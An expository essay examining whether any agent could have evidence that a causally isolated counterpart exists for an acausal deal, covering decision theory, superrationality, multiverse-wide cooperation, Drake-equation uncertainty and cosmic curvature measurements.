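# Epistemic objections to acausal deals: how an agent could know that a distant counterpart exists and knows about it

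## What an acausal deal is and what each party would have to know

An acausal deal is a supposed exchange between two agents who are causally isolated, meaning that neither can send the other anything, observe the other, or punish the other for cheating. Each still does something the other wants, because it expects the other to do the same in return. Each agent's distant partner is called its counterpart. Most writers on the subject, many of them on internet forums, call such a deal "acausal trade". The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and aims, and it grew out of puzzles in which two people who cannot communicate would both gain if both made a sacrifice.

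An agent can benefit a counterpart it can never reach if the counterpart cares about what happens in places it will never see, as people care about suffering in distant countries or past centuries. Suppose one agent values time above everything and another values space. If the agent that values time has plenty of room and very little time, it can do little for its own aims and a great deal for the other's. An agent in the opposite position could do the same in return. Both would gain, provided each had some reason to think that the other existed and was reasoning along the same lines. The epistemic question about acausal deals is whether anyone could have such a reason. The easiest way to see how much knowledge a deal requires is to start with a case in which the players are given all they need.

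### Two copies in two rooms

An experimenter runs two copies of one computer program in separate rooms, with identical inputs. Each copy wants money for itself and does not care what the other gets. Each can keep a thousand dollars or leave it, and if it leaves the money, the experimenter gives the other copy a million dollars. They play once and cannot communicate. The amounts come from the philosopher David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Leaving the thousand amounts to paying it so that the other copy gets a million, so the two moves can be called "pay" and "keep".

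| Dollars to A, dollars to B | B pays | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 | 0 and 1,001,000 |
| **A keeps** | 1,001,000 and 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets a thousand more by keeping, and the same holds for B. But if both keep, each gets only a thousand instead of the million each would get if neither kept.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. A's choice has no effect on B's, so a causal decision theorist in A's place assigns the same probability q to B's paying whether or not A pays. Paying is then worth q times a million, and keeping is worth a thousand more, so keeping is better for every value of q.

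According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act one would most like to learn one had chosen. Here q depends on A's choice. Two copies of a deterministic program produce the same output from the same inputs, so B certainly makes the same choice as A. This rules out the two cells of the table in which the copies differ, leaving a million for paying and a thousand for keeping, so the evidential decision theorist pays.

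Lewis took the causal side. He thought it rational to keep the thousand however alike the two players are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each will get the million or not regardless of what it does. John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of case. He imagined a universe with two mirror-image halves and a double of himself in the other half. When he throws a stone and kills a bird, a second bird dies in the other half. His double threw the stone that killed it, so Leslie did not cause the second death, but he did make certain of it. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation" and argued that it is just as good as causation for getting things done. He thought the argument for keeping the thousand wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected, when the only connection they lack is a causal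 one.

Neither author thought the puzzle depended on perfect copies. Lewis compared the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor gives you a million if it has predicted that you will decline a thousand. He pointed out that another person in your predicament can serve as a rough predictor of you. He also calculated that the two decision theories disagree when the average of your probability that the other will match you if you pay and your probability that the other will match you if you keep exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the thousand to the million. That threshold is 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than chance.

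### From a twin to an empty room

The party in the other room could instead be a stranger who doesn't share the first party's code. In *Metamagical Themas*, Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a trial of roughly this kind that he ran in 1983 for his *Scientific American* column. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose either C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move to be played against each of the nineteen others. If two players cooperated, each would get $3. If both defected, each would get $1. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

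Hofstadter hoped that his friends would argue that if reason determines an answer, everyone in the same position will reach it, as two schoolchildren both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. All twenty would therefore make the same choice, and each need only ask whether it is better for everyone to cooperate or for everyone to defect. Instead, fourteen defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six cooperators got 15 each. Even the cooperators gave him little comfort, since one had tossed a coin and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The result is a reason not to assume that clever people in the same position will treat their own choices as evidence about one another, though it does not refute an argument about what ideal reasoners would do.

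His friends did, however, know from the letter that nineteen other people existed, had received the same letter, and were thinking about the same question. All of this knowledge is lost if the shared building is removed and the other agent is somewhere no signal from here will ever reach, with no experimenter to brief it and no table of payoffs. Even if you were still certain that it existed, you would not know what it wanted or whether it had ever thought about agents like you. An agent that has never considered you may happen to do something you like, but it would have done so whether or not you did anything in return.

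In the last version of the case, you have no assurance that anyone is in the other room. You have your thousand dollars, the door is closed, and you have heard nothing from the other side. Leslie's narrator discovers his double by reaching out to what he takes for a mirror and touching flesh. You have no such contact, so your payment may go to an empty room, with nobody there to pay you.

### The conditions, and a sum

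An acausal deal needs four things. A suitable counterpart must exist, or be probable enough to matter (the existence condition). Each party must take the other, or agents of its kind, into account (the mutual knowledge condition). The counterpart must be more likely to reciprocate if you do your part than if you don't, and the difference between those two probabilities is called dependence. Finally, you need a reason to let this possible counterpart guide your choice when others would want something different from you. The selection problem is the question of what that reason could be.

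Existence, mutual knowledge and dependence fit into a single test. Paying is worthwhile only if

p × k × d × b > c,

where p is the probability that the counterpart exists, k the probability that, if it exists, it considers agents like you, d the dependence, b the benefit to you if it reciprocates, and c the cost to you of paying. The inequality is bookkeeping, not a formula from the literature, and its use is to keep separate doubts in separate columns. It rests on one simplification, namely that your own decision to pay tells you nothing about whether the counterpart exists or has thought of you, so that p and k are the same whichever way you choose.

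When p and k both equal 1, the test is equivalent to Lewis's threshold. He averages two probabilities, m (the other matches you if you pay) and n (the other matches you if you keep). The other then pays with probability m if you pay and 1 − n if you keep, so d = m + n − 1. Lewis requires the average of m and n to exceed (1 + r)/2, which means that m + n − 1 must exceed r. Since r is the cost divided by the benefit, this is the same as d × b > c. For his prisoners, who each know that the other is there and faces the same choice, a dependence of a little over one in a thousand is enough. The terms p and k account for everything the empty room adds to the problem.

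Suppose, with invented figures, that the counterpart has a 50 per cent chance of existing (p = 0.5) and, if it exists, a 40 per cent chance of considering agents like you (k = 0.4). If it does, it reciprocates with probability 0.8 when you cooperate and 0.2 when you do not, so d = 0.6. You give up 1 by cooperating and gain 10 if it reciprocates. The expected gain from cooperating is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2, which is more than you give up, so you should cooperate. If k were 0.2 instead, the expected gain would be 0.6 and you should not cooperate, even though the counterpart is just as likely to exist, as similar to you and as generous. The break-even value of k is one third. An agent in the empty room would need grounds for placing k above or below that figure, and it is hard to say offhand what would count as grounds for choosing 0.4 over 0.2, or even over one in a billion.

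The counterpart must make its own calculation, using its estimate of the probability that you exist. If the result is too low, it won't do its part whatever you do, and d is zero however good your own estimates are. Your estimate of d therefore depends on what you think the counterpart believes about you. Hofstadter saw that something like this was needed even among his twenty correspondents. He wrote that the players must not only be rational but also rely on the others to be rational, rely on their relying on everyone to be rational, and so on. He called a group of reasoners who rely on each other in this way superrational. Game theorists would recognise this as a requirement for common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

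He also described how easily the arrangement can fail, using a game that he credits to the logician Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets 100 dollars. If nobody pushes, everyone gets 1,000, but a single push leaves those who held back with nothing. The only motive to push is doubt about the others, since each player does best if everyone refrains. A player suspects that one of the others might push, realises that they must suspect the same, and so becomes more suspicious. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". If each of the nineteen others refrains independently with probability q, holding back is worth an expected 1,000 times q to the nineteenth power, which exceeds 100 dollars only when q is above about 0.89. So even though the players know that the others exist, if each thinks every other player has a 12 per cent chance of pushing,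 they all do better to push, and each gets 100 dollars instead of 1,000.

The inequality covers one counterpart at a time, so it has no term for the selection problem. A second possible agent, with the same p, k, d and b as the first, might reward you for *not* paying the first. The two expected gains would then cancel, leaving only the cost of the payment. An agent may therefore be satisfied about existence, mutual knowledge and dependence and still have no reason to pay.

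### The objection from causation

One familiar objection to acausal deals, from causal decision theory, does not depend on what the parties know. Causal decision theorists hold that evidence about what others are doing gives an agent no reason to act unless the act affects what they do. Causally isolated agents cannot affect each other, so the dependence d gives them no reason to act, however large it is. Lewis would have kept the thousand against a perfect twin in the next room, even with complete certainty about the twin, so further information would not have changed his choice.

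The epistemic objections matter to someone who would pay the twin but is unsure whether to pay a stranger who may not exist. They only arise if a correlation between two agents' choices can be a reason for choosing, so what follows assumes this for the sake of argument. If Lewis was right that it can't be, the epistemic objections are superfluous. If he was wrong, it is still an open question whether anyone could ever have good reason to believe that p, k and d are large enough.

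### From superrationality to acausal trade

The question became pressing gradually, as writers gave up one assumption after another. Hofstadter's players knew of one another and had good reason to think they were alike. In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) took up the same dilemma while arguing that genuine choice is possible in a mechanical, even deterministic, universe. He used the phrase "acausal self-interest" for the motive to cooperate when your cooperation cannot cause the other party's but may entail it.

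Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gives a simpler version of the argument. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 99 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 dollars and the other player gets nothing. The talk stipulates that both players can find the correct solution. If I, as a correct solver, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do here, so my opponent would cooperate too. I can know this the way I can know your answer to an addition problem, by doing the addition myself.

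Drescher then dropped the requirement that the person you help be the person who helps you. Your decision about one person need only mirror some third person's decision about you. He acknowledged that the argument requires all the participants to be perfectly rational and aware of one another's rationality, so both p and k in the inequality were still 1. He knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of reasoners who fall short of this.

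Joshua Fox (2012) dropped the assumption in *Acausal trade*, an entry he wrote that March for the wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. (Eight other editors have also worked on the text, according to *Gems from the Wiki*, a later repost with Fox as a co-author.) The entry describes two agents who cooperate although they cannot communicate, influence each other, or be certain that the other exists. They don't have to be identical or similar, or want the same things. Each agent cooperates because it expects the other to predict its behaviour well and to respond in kind.

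This is a much larger claim than Hofstadter's, and its two changes are hard to combine. A copy can easily predict its twin by noticing what it is inclined to do itself, and Drescher's correct solvers can do nearly the same. When the parties need not be alike, that method is no longer reliable, and each needs another way to predict an agent it has never observed. How dependence could arise between such agents is also a hard question. For this reason, a later proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), again relies on likeness, though the partners are just as far away. Under ECL, agents across a very large universe gain by each serving a mixture of one another's values.

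Fox replaced knowledge of the counterpart's existence with probability. Each agent must infer that there is some chance that an agent of the sort that would trade with it exists. The entry offers two grounds for this inference. A superintelligence might reason that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, and that other superintelligences are therefore likely to have arisen. Human beings can also be confident that there are other people with goals and circumstances like theirs, even when they have no particular person in mind. The second inference is a good one, but it relies on people having met many other people. Nobody has met an agent beyond all causal reach, so a value of p for such an agent must either come from some other kind of evidence or be unsupported.

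## The sceptic's case: no evidence that the counterpart exists

A sceptic about acausal deals holds that any value of p for a causally isolated agent is unsupported. The argument has five steps.

1. You and your supposed counterpart are causally isolated, so you cannot observe it, and neither can anyone who might report to you.
2. You can therefore infer its existence only from a general picture of the world, such as a theory of how large the universe is and what laws it obeys.
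3. A general picture of the world describes no particular agent.
4. A deal needs an agent with particular features. It must want something you can supply, be able to supply something you want, and be disposed to reciprocate.
5. You must have added those features yourself, so the partner you propose to pay is your own invention.

The weak point in this argument is the step from "no particular agent" to "your own invention". A general picture of the world can imply that someone fits a description without identifying who. For example, an actuary can expect someone in the city to break a leg this winter without having anyone in mind. The sceptic will answer that the actuary has records of earlier winters, but there are no such records of agents beyond all causal reach.

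### Trading with a figment

*Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) suggests an easy way to find a partner. Suppose your neighbour is in trouble and you can help. You imagine the reverse situation, in which someone like your neighbour can help someone like you, and you suppose that this other neighbour is imagining your situation too. You then help your neighbour, and the imagined neighbour helps the person like you. A commenter called Lumifer objected that "counterfactual" means made up, and asked how anyone can trade with a figment of their own imagination.

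owencb gave two answers. One was that in a large enough multiverse, a reality with many causally isolated regions, the people you picture really exist somewhere, and that your being able to picture them is some evidence of this. The other was that treating the figment as a partner is a convenient rule of thumb, because other real people follow the same rule and everyone does better as a result.

Neither answer provides evidence that the counterpart exists. You could picture the helpful neighbour just as easily if no such person existed anywhere, so being able to picture them is no evidence either way. The partner's likelihood comes from assuming a multiverse, and Lumifer pointed out that anyone who assumes one is no longer talking about a counterfactual person. The rule of thumb works among people who meet each other and so have ordinary evidence that the others exist.

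Another commenter, gjm, asked what would count as a reversed situation. A white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States cannot easily find a world that differs from his own only in that he and his slave have swapped places, because the institutions that made one man an owner and the other a slave, and both men themselves, would also have to be different. owencb agreed that the idea was underspecified. This helps the sceptic, because whoever fills in the missing details decides what the partner is like.

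The argument can support three conclusions. The strongest is that knowledge of a causally isolated agent is impossible in principle. The second is that such knowledge is possible but we happen to have no evidence. The weakest is that we have some evidence, but too little to justify any sacrifice.

### Is such knowledge impossible?

The principle that nobody can know anything about what is causally isolated from them rules out too much, though it would settle the question if it were true. *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an essay against the rule that whatever you can't see doesn't exist, imagines a photon sent into one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect anyone here, even indirectly. It would be silly to think that it vanishes at that moment. The same goes for a ship of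 colonists who will be permanently out of contact by the time they land. If the principle were true, the people who paid for the voyage would have no reason to believe that the colonists were still alive by then, and so no altruistic reason to pay for it.

Philosophers of science had met the problem long before. In *Cosmological Horizons*, Swinburne (1966) gave two ways of reasoning from the observable part of the universe to the rest. We can use the laws of physics to predict how a galaxy we see now will develop after we lose sight of it. We can also use the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is broadly the same everywhere, to infer what to expect in places we have never seen. He also found it odd to define the universe as whatever lies within the horizon, since our only reason to believe in the horizon comes from what we know about things outside it.

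But the case for a counterpart's existence may be weaker than the case for the photon or the ship, because the photon set out from here and people saw the ship being built. *The Fabric of Real Things*, an essay on which statements can be true or false, considers the rule that a statement must concern things you could find by tracing causal links forwards or backwards from yourself. The lost ship meets this rule, because you can trace a link back to the shipyard and then forward to the ship. A distant galaxy presumably meets it too, if it shares an early history with us. A universe with its own laws and no past in common with ours does not, so under this rule a claim about its inhabitants would be neither true nor false. Philosophers who think that knowing about a thing requires some causal connection with it would place much the same things beyond our knowledge.

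The impossibility claim may therefore still hold for universes wholly separate from ours, but only for someone who accepts the rule, which is controversial. The rule's author could not recall reading it anywhere before. Several commenters on *The Fabric of Real Things* replied that causation, like probability, may be a tool for observers with incomplete knowledge. If so, things with no causal link to us could still be real.

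The photon example helps the believer in acausal deals less than it seems to, because we believe the photon still exists on the grounds that very thoroughly tested laws of physics imply it. We can therefore be as confident in the photon as we are in those laws. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* distinguishes this kind of implied invisible from the additional invisible. Someone who believes, for no reason, that the photon hit a speck of dust has added an unobserved event that the laws don't imply. The essay recommends leaving such additions at the probability they had before any evidence came in.

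How low that is depends on how much one has to specify. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, can be made precise by measuring the length of the message needed to state a theory. A theory that takes 100 bits to state has about 2<sup>100</sup> rivals of the same length, so it begins with a probability of around 2<sup>−100</sup>. More galaxies obeying the same equations do not lengthen the message, and a vast universe therefore costs nothing extra. A particular inhabitant does. Suppose that a suitable partner must meet forty independent yes-or-no conditions, that the laws settle none of them, and that each is as likely as not to hold. The chance that a given agent meets them all is then about one in a trillion. (Whether *some* agent meets them is another matter, and depends on how many agents there are.)

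### Do we merely lack evidence?

One defender of acausal deals has tried to show, with two examples, that acting on thin evidence is ordinary. In the first, a friend you trust tells you that putting an apple in a certain machine will send fifty dollars to a charity you like. You can't check, but you put the apple in. In the second, you study history and discover that a past civilisation cared a great deal about apples being in particular places, paid for this with gifts to charity, and wanted its legacy to last. You know of nothing that destroyed it, so you conclude that its descendants probably exist and would still pay, and you put an apple in the right spot.

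The defender argues that ordinary trade usually involves two contacts, one to learn what the other side wants and one to check that it has delivered. People sometimes trade without one of these, and an acausal deal merely lacks both. Like any trade, it is a bet, and it is worth taking if the return is still worth having after being discounted for the chance that it never comes.

A critic replied that the example assumes evidence that would be missing in a real acausal deal. The student has historical records, which reached her through an unbroken chain of causes, and from them she knows that the civilisation existed, what it wanted and how it paid. There are no such records for a causally isolated partner. The critic added that there might be any of infinitely many civilisations, that perhaps one in 10<sup>100</sup> of them cares where apples lie, and that none of those has heard of you,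 your apple or your favourite charity. Another reader noticed a second causal link in the example. The descendants will presumably check whether the apple is there, and its presence then causes the donation.

In the inequality, the records supply p and b, and the inspection supplies d. Without them, the advice to discount for uncertainty is still sound, but the student has nothing to apply the discount to. The defender conceded that the example probably wasn't a good one, and claimed only that there is nothing weird about the idea that such deals exist. The example supports that claim, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has evidence for a real deal.

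The critic's figure of one in 10<sup>100</sup> is no better supported than the defender's optimism, because nobody has counted civilisations. Missing evidence would show that the partner is unlikely only if we would expect to see evidence of a partner that existed, and causal isolation guarantees that we would not. A sceptic who relies on missing evidence can therefore say that p, the probability that the partner exists, is unsupported, but not that it is tiny.

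Nothing from an isolated counterpart reaches us, so even the cleverest astronomer couldn't observe it. Any new evidence that it exists would have to come from better instruments and better minds improving the general picture from which we infer what lies out of reach. The defender thinks evidence might still turn up, because intelligence is partly the ability to get information out of what looks like noise. Features of the Martian surface that once looked random turned out to be signs of water, and the background radiation may hold more information than anyone has yet extracted. But the Martian features could be studied only because light from Mars reaches our telescopes.

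### What lies beyond the light cone

In a LessWrong thread on trade across the multiverse, one participant argued that we know neither the extent nor the shape of what lies outside our light cone, and perhaps not even its physical laws. Our light cone consists of the places and times from which light could have reached us and those that light from here could still reach. The whole might not be much larger than the part we can see. If it is finite, we don't know how many agents it contains or what share of them would deal with us. If it is infinite, we need a measure, a rule for how much weight each world or agent gets, and we may not find one we like.

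The same participant doubted that the question "is it real?" can always be answered with a probability. "Exists" means different things when we say that a keyboard exists and that the square root of two exists. Much of what we associate with the word "real" involves causes and effects, which are missing for an isolated partner.

These are separate problems, and they don't affect every proposed partner equally. A planet far beyond the horizon, in the same space and under the same laws as ours, would be as real as Mars, and we just don't know about it. The participant was willing to treat such places as real. A universe specified only by its mathematics is a harder case. Its p may be undefined as well as unknown, because until someone says what it would mean for the inhabitants to exist, p isn't the probability of anything in particular.

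A defender in the thread thought this was easy, because an advanced civilisation could survey the technological species inside its own light cone and extrapolate, or simulate how such species develop. Such a survey would be evidence, but we currently know of only one technological species, ourselves, and extrapolating even from a longer list would mean assuming that places we can't see resemble places we can. This assumption is Swinburne's cosmological principle, applied to minds as well as galaxies. It is reasonable within one physical universe, but there is no obvious reason to accept it across universes whose laws differ.

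### Is a probability enough?

The standard reply to the whole argument is that a decision requires only a probability, not knowledge. A shipowner buys insurance without knowing whether the ship will sink. In the wiki entry on acausal trade, Fox grants that an agent with complicated goals, needing a complicated mix of resources, may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing. It can still assign probabilities to many possible partners and do favours for one or more of them in proportion to how likely it thinks each is to exist. Fox expects the favours to balance well enough for everyone to gain, at least as the traders approach the limit of superintelligence.

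A similar exchange took place under *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a forum post on why someone might simulate our world. One commenter wrote that we can't be very sure acausal trade is real, and another asked whether we need to be. They were arguing mainly about decision theory, but the same question applies to the counterpart's existence.

The reply shows that even weak evidence can justify a sacrifice. In the empty room, k is 0.4 and d is 0.6. With those figures, if the benefit is ten times the sacrifice, you should make the sacrifice when p is above about 0.42. If p is only one in a million, you should still make it when the benefit is more than about 4.2 million times as large. As long as p, k and d are all above zero, some ratio of benefit to sacrifice is large enough.

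This victory is uncomfortable because the person imagining the partner can also imagine the benefit. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* gives the example of undetectable demons who will torture an unimaginably large number of victims, somewhere you can never check, if you ever say the word "Niblick". The essay admits that, in theory, its advice to ignore additional invisibles fails in such cases. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a scenario in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a minute chance he is honest seems to oblige you to hand over your wallet. An acausal deal can have the same form. The defender of the apple example acknowledged the problem without claiming to solve it, and answered the complaint that acausal deals sound like prayer by saying that prayer is also a good bet if the credence and the benefit are high enough relative to what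 you give up. That answer is consistent, but a principle that recommends every unseen benefactor whose promises are large enough doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe in one.

The reply therefore depends on a justified value of p but gives no way to find one. Nobody has a sample of isolated regions in which to count the agents who reciprocate, whereas shipowners and their insurers have records of earlier voyages. One could instead use a rule that gives simpler possibilities more weight. The best known is Solomonoff induction, which weights each hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. One good reason to trust such a rule is that it predicts well, but a sceptic in the same LessWrong thread observed that beliefs about other universes make no difference to any prediction. Success at predicting what we later observe is not obviously a reason to trust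 the rule about what nobody here will ever observe. Program length also depends on the programming language, so two people can follow the rule correctly and reach different values of p.

### Nothing to correct a mistake

If someone adopts a value of p anyway and it is badly wrong, they would find out in most situations. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain every day will soon discover the error in a dry month. Hofstadter learned from his friends' replies that most of them had defected.

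An agent that acts to benefit an isolated counterpart gets no such replies. If the counterpart exists and reciprocates, the benefit arrives somewhere the agent will never see, so the agent observes exactly what it would if there were no counterpart. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Here the observations are equally likely either way, so someone who begins with p at one half and someone who begins with p at one in a billion can each do this a thousand times and finish with the value they started with. Neither will see an attempt fail, so neither will gain a reason to stop.

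Thinking longer may not reveal the error either. In the argument under *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, the more cautious commenter declined to defer much to people who had thought about acausal trade at length, arguing that people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas. This applies to sceptics too. Because there is no outcome to check their beliefs against, people who spend a long time thinking about counterparts may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

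Stuart Armstrong, who wrote a series of posts on acausal trade, calls the estimates extreme guesswork and says that the other agents exist only in our heads, though he does not mean that they are fictional. He thinks that trade with them is still possible, but that it probably requires an absurdly high number of potential agents to make up for the guesswork, and he warns against forgetting our own biases. A high number helps if suitable agents are rare, but much less if we don't know how rare they are. If there are 10<sup>30</sup> agents and one in 10<sup>10</sup> is suitable, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible partners. If the true share is one in 10<sup>40</sup>, the expected number of partners is only 10<sup>-10</sup>, and we could not find out by observation which share is correct.

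It would be unfair to demand that we check every belief about distant places on the spot. Nobody will ever check on the photon, but if the laws that imply its survival were wrong, experiments here would have a good chance of exposing the mistake. We can correct an estimate of p in the same indirect way, to the extent that it follows from claims we can test nearby. Some of what goes into p can be tested this way, including the size and uniformity of the universe and, with more difficulty, how often intelligent life arises. It is much harder to test what such life would want from us and whether it would reciprocate.

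## The reply that a large enough world contains a counterpart

Defenders of acausal deals agree that nobody can detect a particular counterpart, but they say nobody needs to. If the world is large enough, agents of the right kind almost certainly exist somewhere, just as someone in a large city almost certainly breaks a leg each winter.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) combined this premise with Hofstadter's superrationality to build the proposal now called ECL. He thinks neither idea has much practical effect alone. Superrationality adds little on Earth because we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices provide, and a vast universe seems irrelevant to people who can affect only a small part of it.

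In one of Oesterheld's examples, you care only about reducing suffering and live where little suffering is left, while another agent cares mainly about art and has plenty of art around her. Like the agents that valued time and space, each of you could do more for the other's aims than for your own. You have no evidence that this particular agent exists. Oesterheld relies instead on the general claim that a vast world probably contains beings like us and that some of them think about such situations as we do.

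Like Drescher, he doesn't require the agent you help to be the one who helps you. If A can benefit only B, B only C, and C only A, all three can still gain. So if agents are numerous and varied enough, you don't need a single partner whose abilities match your wants.

### One small chance, many places

Let f be the chance that a suitable agent arises in any one place, and N the number of places. If the places are independent, the chance that none of them contains such an agent is (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. The existence term in the inequality is therefore

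p = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>.

The table shows what happens when f is 10<sup>−30</sup>.

| Number of places, N | Expected number of suitable agents, N × f | Probability of at least one, p |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10<sup>29</sup> | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10<sup>31</sup> | 10 | 0.99995 |

A thousandfold increase in N raises p from one per cent to near certainty, and the change happens around N = 1/f. The sceptic's forty yes-or-no conditions are no obstacle in principle. Only one agent in a trillion meets them all, which makes f a trillion times smaller, but a world ten trillion times larger more than offsets this.

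If N is infinite, p is 1 for any f above zero, as long as f doesn't dwindle from place to place. We also have some evidence that f is above zero, since Earth contains people who want different things and have thought about acausal deals. Whatever the laws of physics allowed here they allow wherever the same laws hold. (Whether any of these people would really reciprocate is less clear.)

Oesterheld uses a box of a million balls to make a similar point about correlations between agents. If you know that each draw independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. But suppose you know only that the share of blue balls is either one in a thousand or zero, with equal probability. Then there is an even chance that the box has no blue balls, and a bigger box filled in the same way wouldn't lower that chance. The calculation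 that a counterpart exists is like the first case only if we know f. Otherwise it is like the second.

### How often do civilisations arise?

The least certain part of f is how often intelligent life arises at all. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines this frequency to explain why we see no sign of anyone else among so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Most use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues object that this amounts to claiming certainty about all seven.

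They show the effect with an invented case. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an expected 100 civilisations and a probability of only 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup> that there are none. But drawing the nine factors at random from their ranges gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The stars are independent of one another once the factors are fixed, but they all share the same factors, so if one factor is far lower than guessed, it is lower at every star.

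The real uncertainties are much wider. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about star formation at less than a factor of ten, and the uncertainty about the origin of life at 200 orders of magnitude or more. In some models, the waiting time for a working molecule to assemble by chance grows exponentially with its size, so moderate uncertainty about the size produces enormous uncertainty about the rate. They represent the rate by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and centre it on one origin of life per habitable planet, an assumption that favours life and so works against their argument. Even so, they get a 52 per cent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 38 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe.

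Accounting for our failure to see any other civilisation raises the second figure to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which evidence one counts. Unsuccessful searches for signals from nearby stars hardly change it, but the absence of any sign that a civilisation has spread through the galaxy raises it a great deal.

ECL is compatible with an empty observable universe, because the counterparts may all be beyond the horizon. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that other civilisations are probably extremely far away and quite possibly unreachable for ever. But on their distribution, the world would have to be vastly larger than the observable universe to make a second civilisation nearly certain. A rough calculation from their bell curve suggests that a space two thousand times as large would reduce the 38 per cent by only two or three percentage points. Bringing it below 1 per cent would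 take something like 10<sup>100</sup> observable universes. That is the size needed for a second civilisation of any kind, and the forty conditions would add only another twelve orders of magnitude.

### How large is space?

The most straightforward way to get so many places is for ordinary space to be infinite. If matter is spread evenly, cosmologists can describe the curvature of space with a number called Ω<sub>K</sub>. When Ω<sub>K</sub> is negative, space is closed, which means it curves back on itself like the surface of a ball and has a finite volume. When it is zero, space is flat, and when it is positive, space is open. Flat and open spaces are infinite in their simplest forms, but a flat space can also join up with itself, so that a traveller who goes far enough in one direction comes back from the other. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark 2003) reported that tests for such looped shapes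 had found no support for them.

The main evidence on curvature comes from the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light we can observe. *Combining CMB datasets with consistent foreground modelling* (2025) gives separate estimates from the Planck satellite, the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile (ACT) and the South Pole Telescope (SPT). *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) combines Planck and ACT data with measurements of the nearer universe. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combines all three CMB datasets with distances from DESI, an instrument that maps galaxies. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) uses DESI data and exploding stars instead of the CMB.

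| Data | Ω<sub>K</sub>, with 68 per cent error bars |
|---|---|
| Planck alone | −0.015 (+0.011, −0.009) |
| ACT alone | −0.006 (+0.020, −0.016) |
| SPT alone | 0.003 (+0.019, −0.014) |
| Planck and ACT, with nearer-universe data | 0.0019 ± 0.0015 |
| Planck, ACT and SPT, with DESI | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 |
| Exploding stars (Union3 sample) and DESI | 0.260 (+0.124, −0.127) |

Nobody has clearly detected curvature. An earlier analysis of the Planck data put it at −0.044, which suggested a closed universe, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) calls Planck the historical outlier and links its result to a known anomaly in the same data. More recent combinations of data lean slightly towards an open universe. Planck, ACT and SPT combined with DESI give a result about 2.5 standard deviations from flat, and *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*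 (2026) finds 2.4, which falls below 2 with a different treatment of the microwave data. Turner and colleagues also find that each of three samples of exploding stars favours an open universe by about two standard deviations. However, their error bars are about a hundred times wider than the best combined ones, and the result from one sample changes sign when they leave out the nearer stars.

The probability that space is infinite, given these measurements, depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who started with no preference among values of Ω<sub>K</sub>, and took the error bars at face value, would give a closed universe about a 10 per cent chance using the fourth row of the table and about 1 per cent using the fifth. Someone who thought from the start that space might be exactly flat would get different probabilities. Using older data, Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications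 of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size of the Universe*, found a probability of exact flatness of 98.6 per cent under one set of starting assumptions and 46.2 per cent under another.

A lower bound on size depends less on the starting assumptions. The ACT combination implies that a closed universe must have a radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years, with 95 per cent confidence. The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years, so a closed universe at that limit, in its simplest shape, would have nearly two thousand times its volume. Vardanyan and colleagues had earlier estimated, with 99 per cent probability, that the whole universe is at least 251 times as large as the observable part. These bounds add about three orders of magnitude to N, but offsetting the uncertainty about life would take something like a hundred orders of magnitude.

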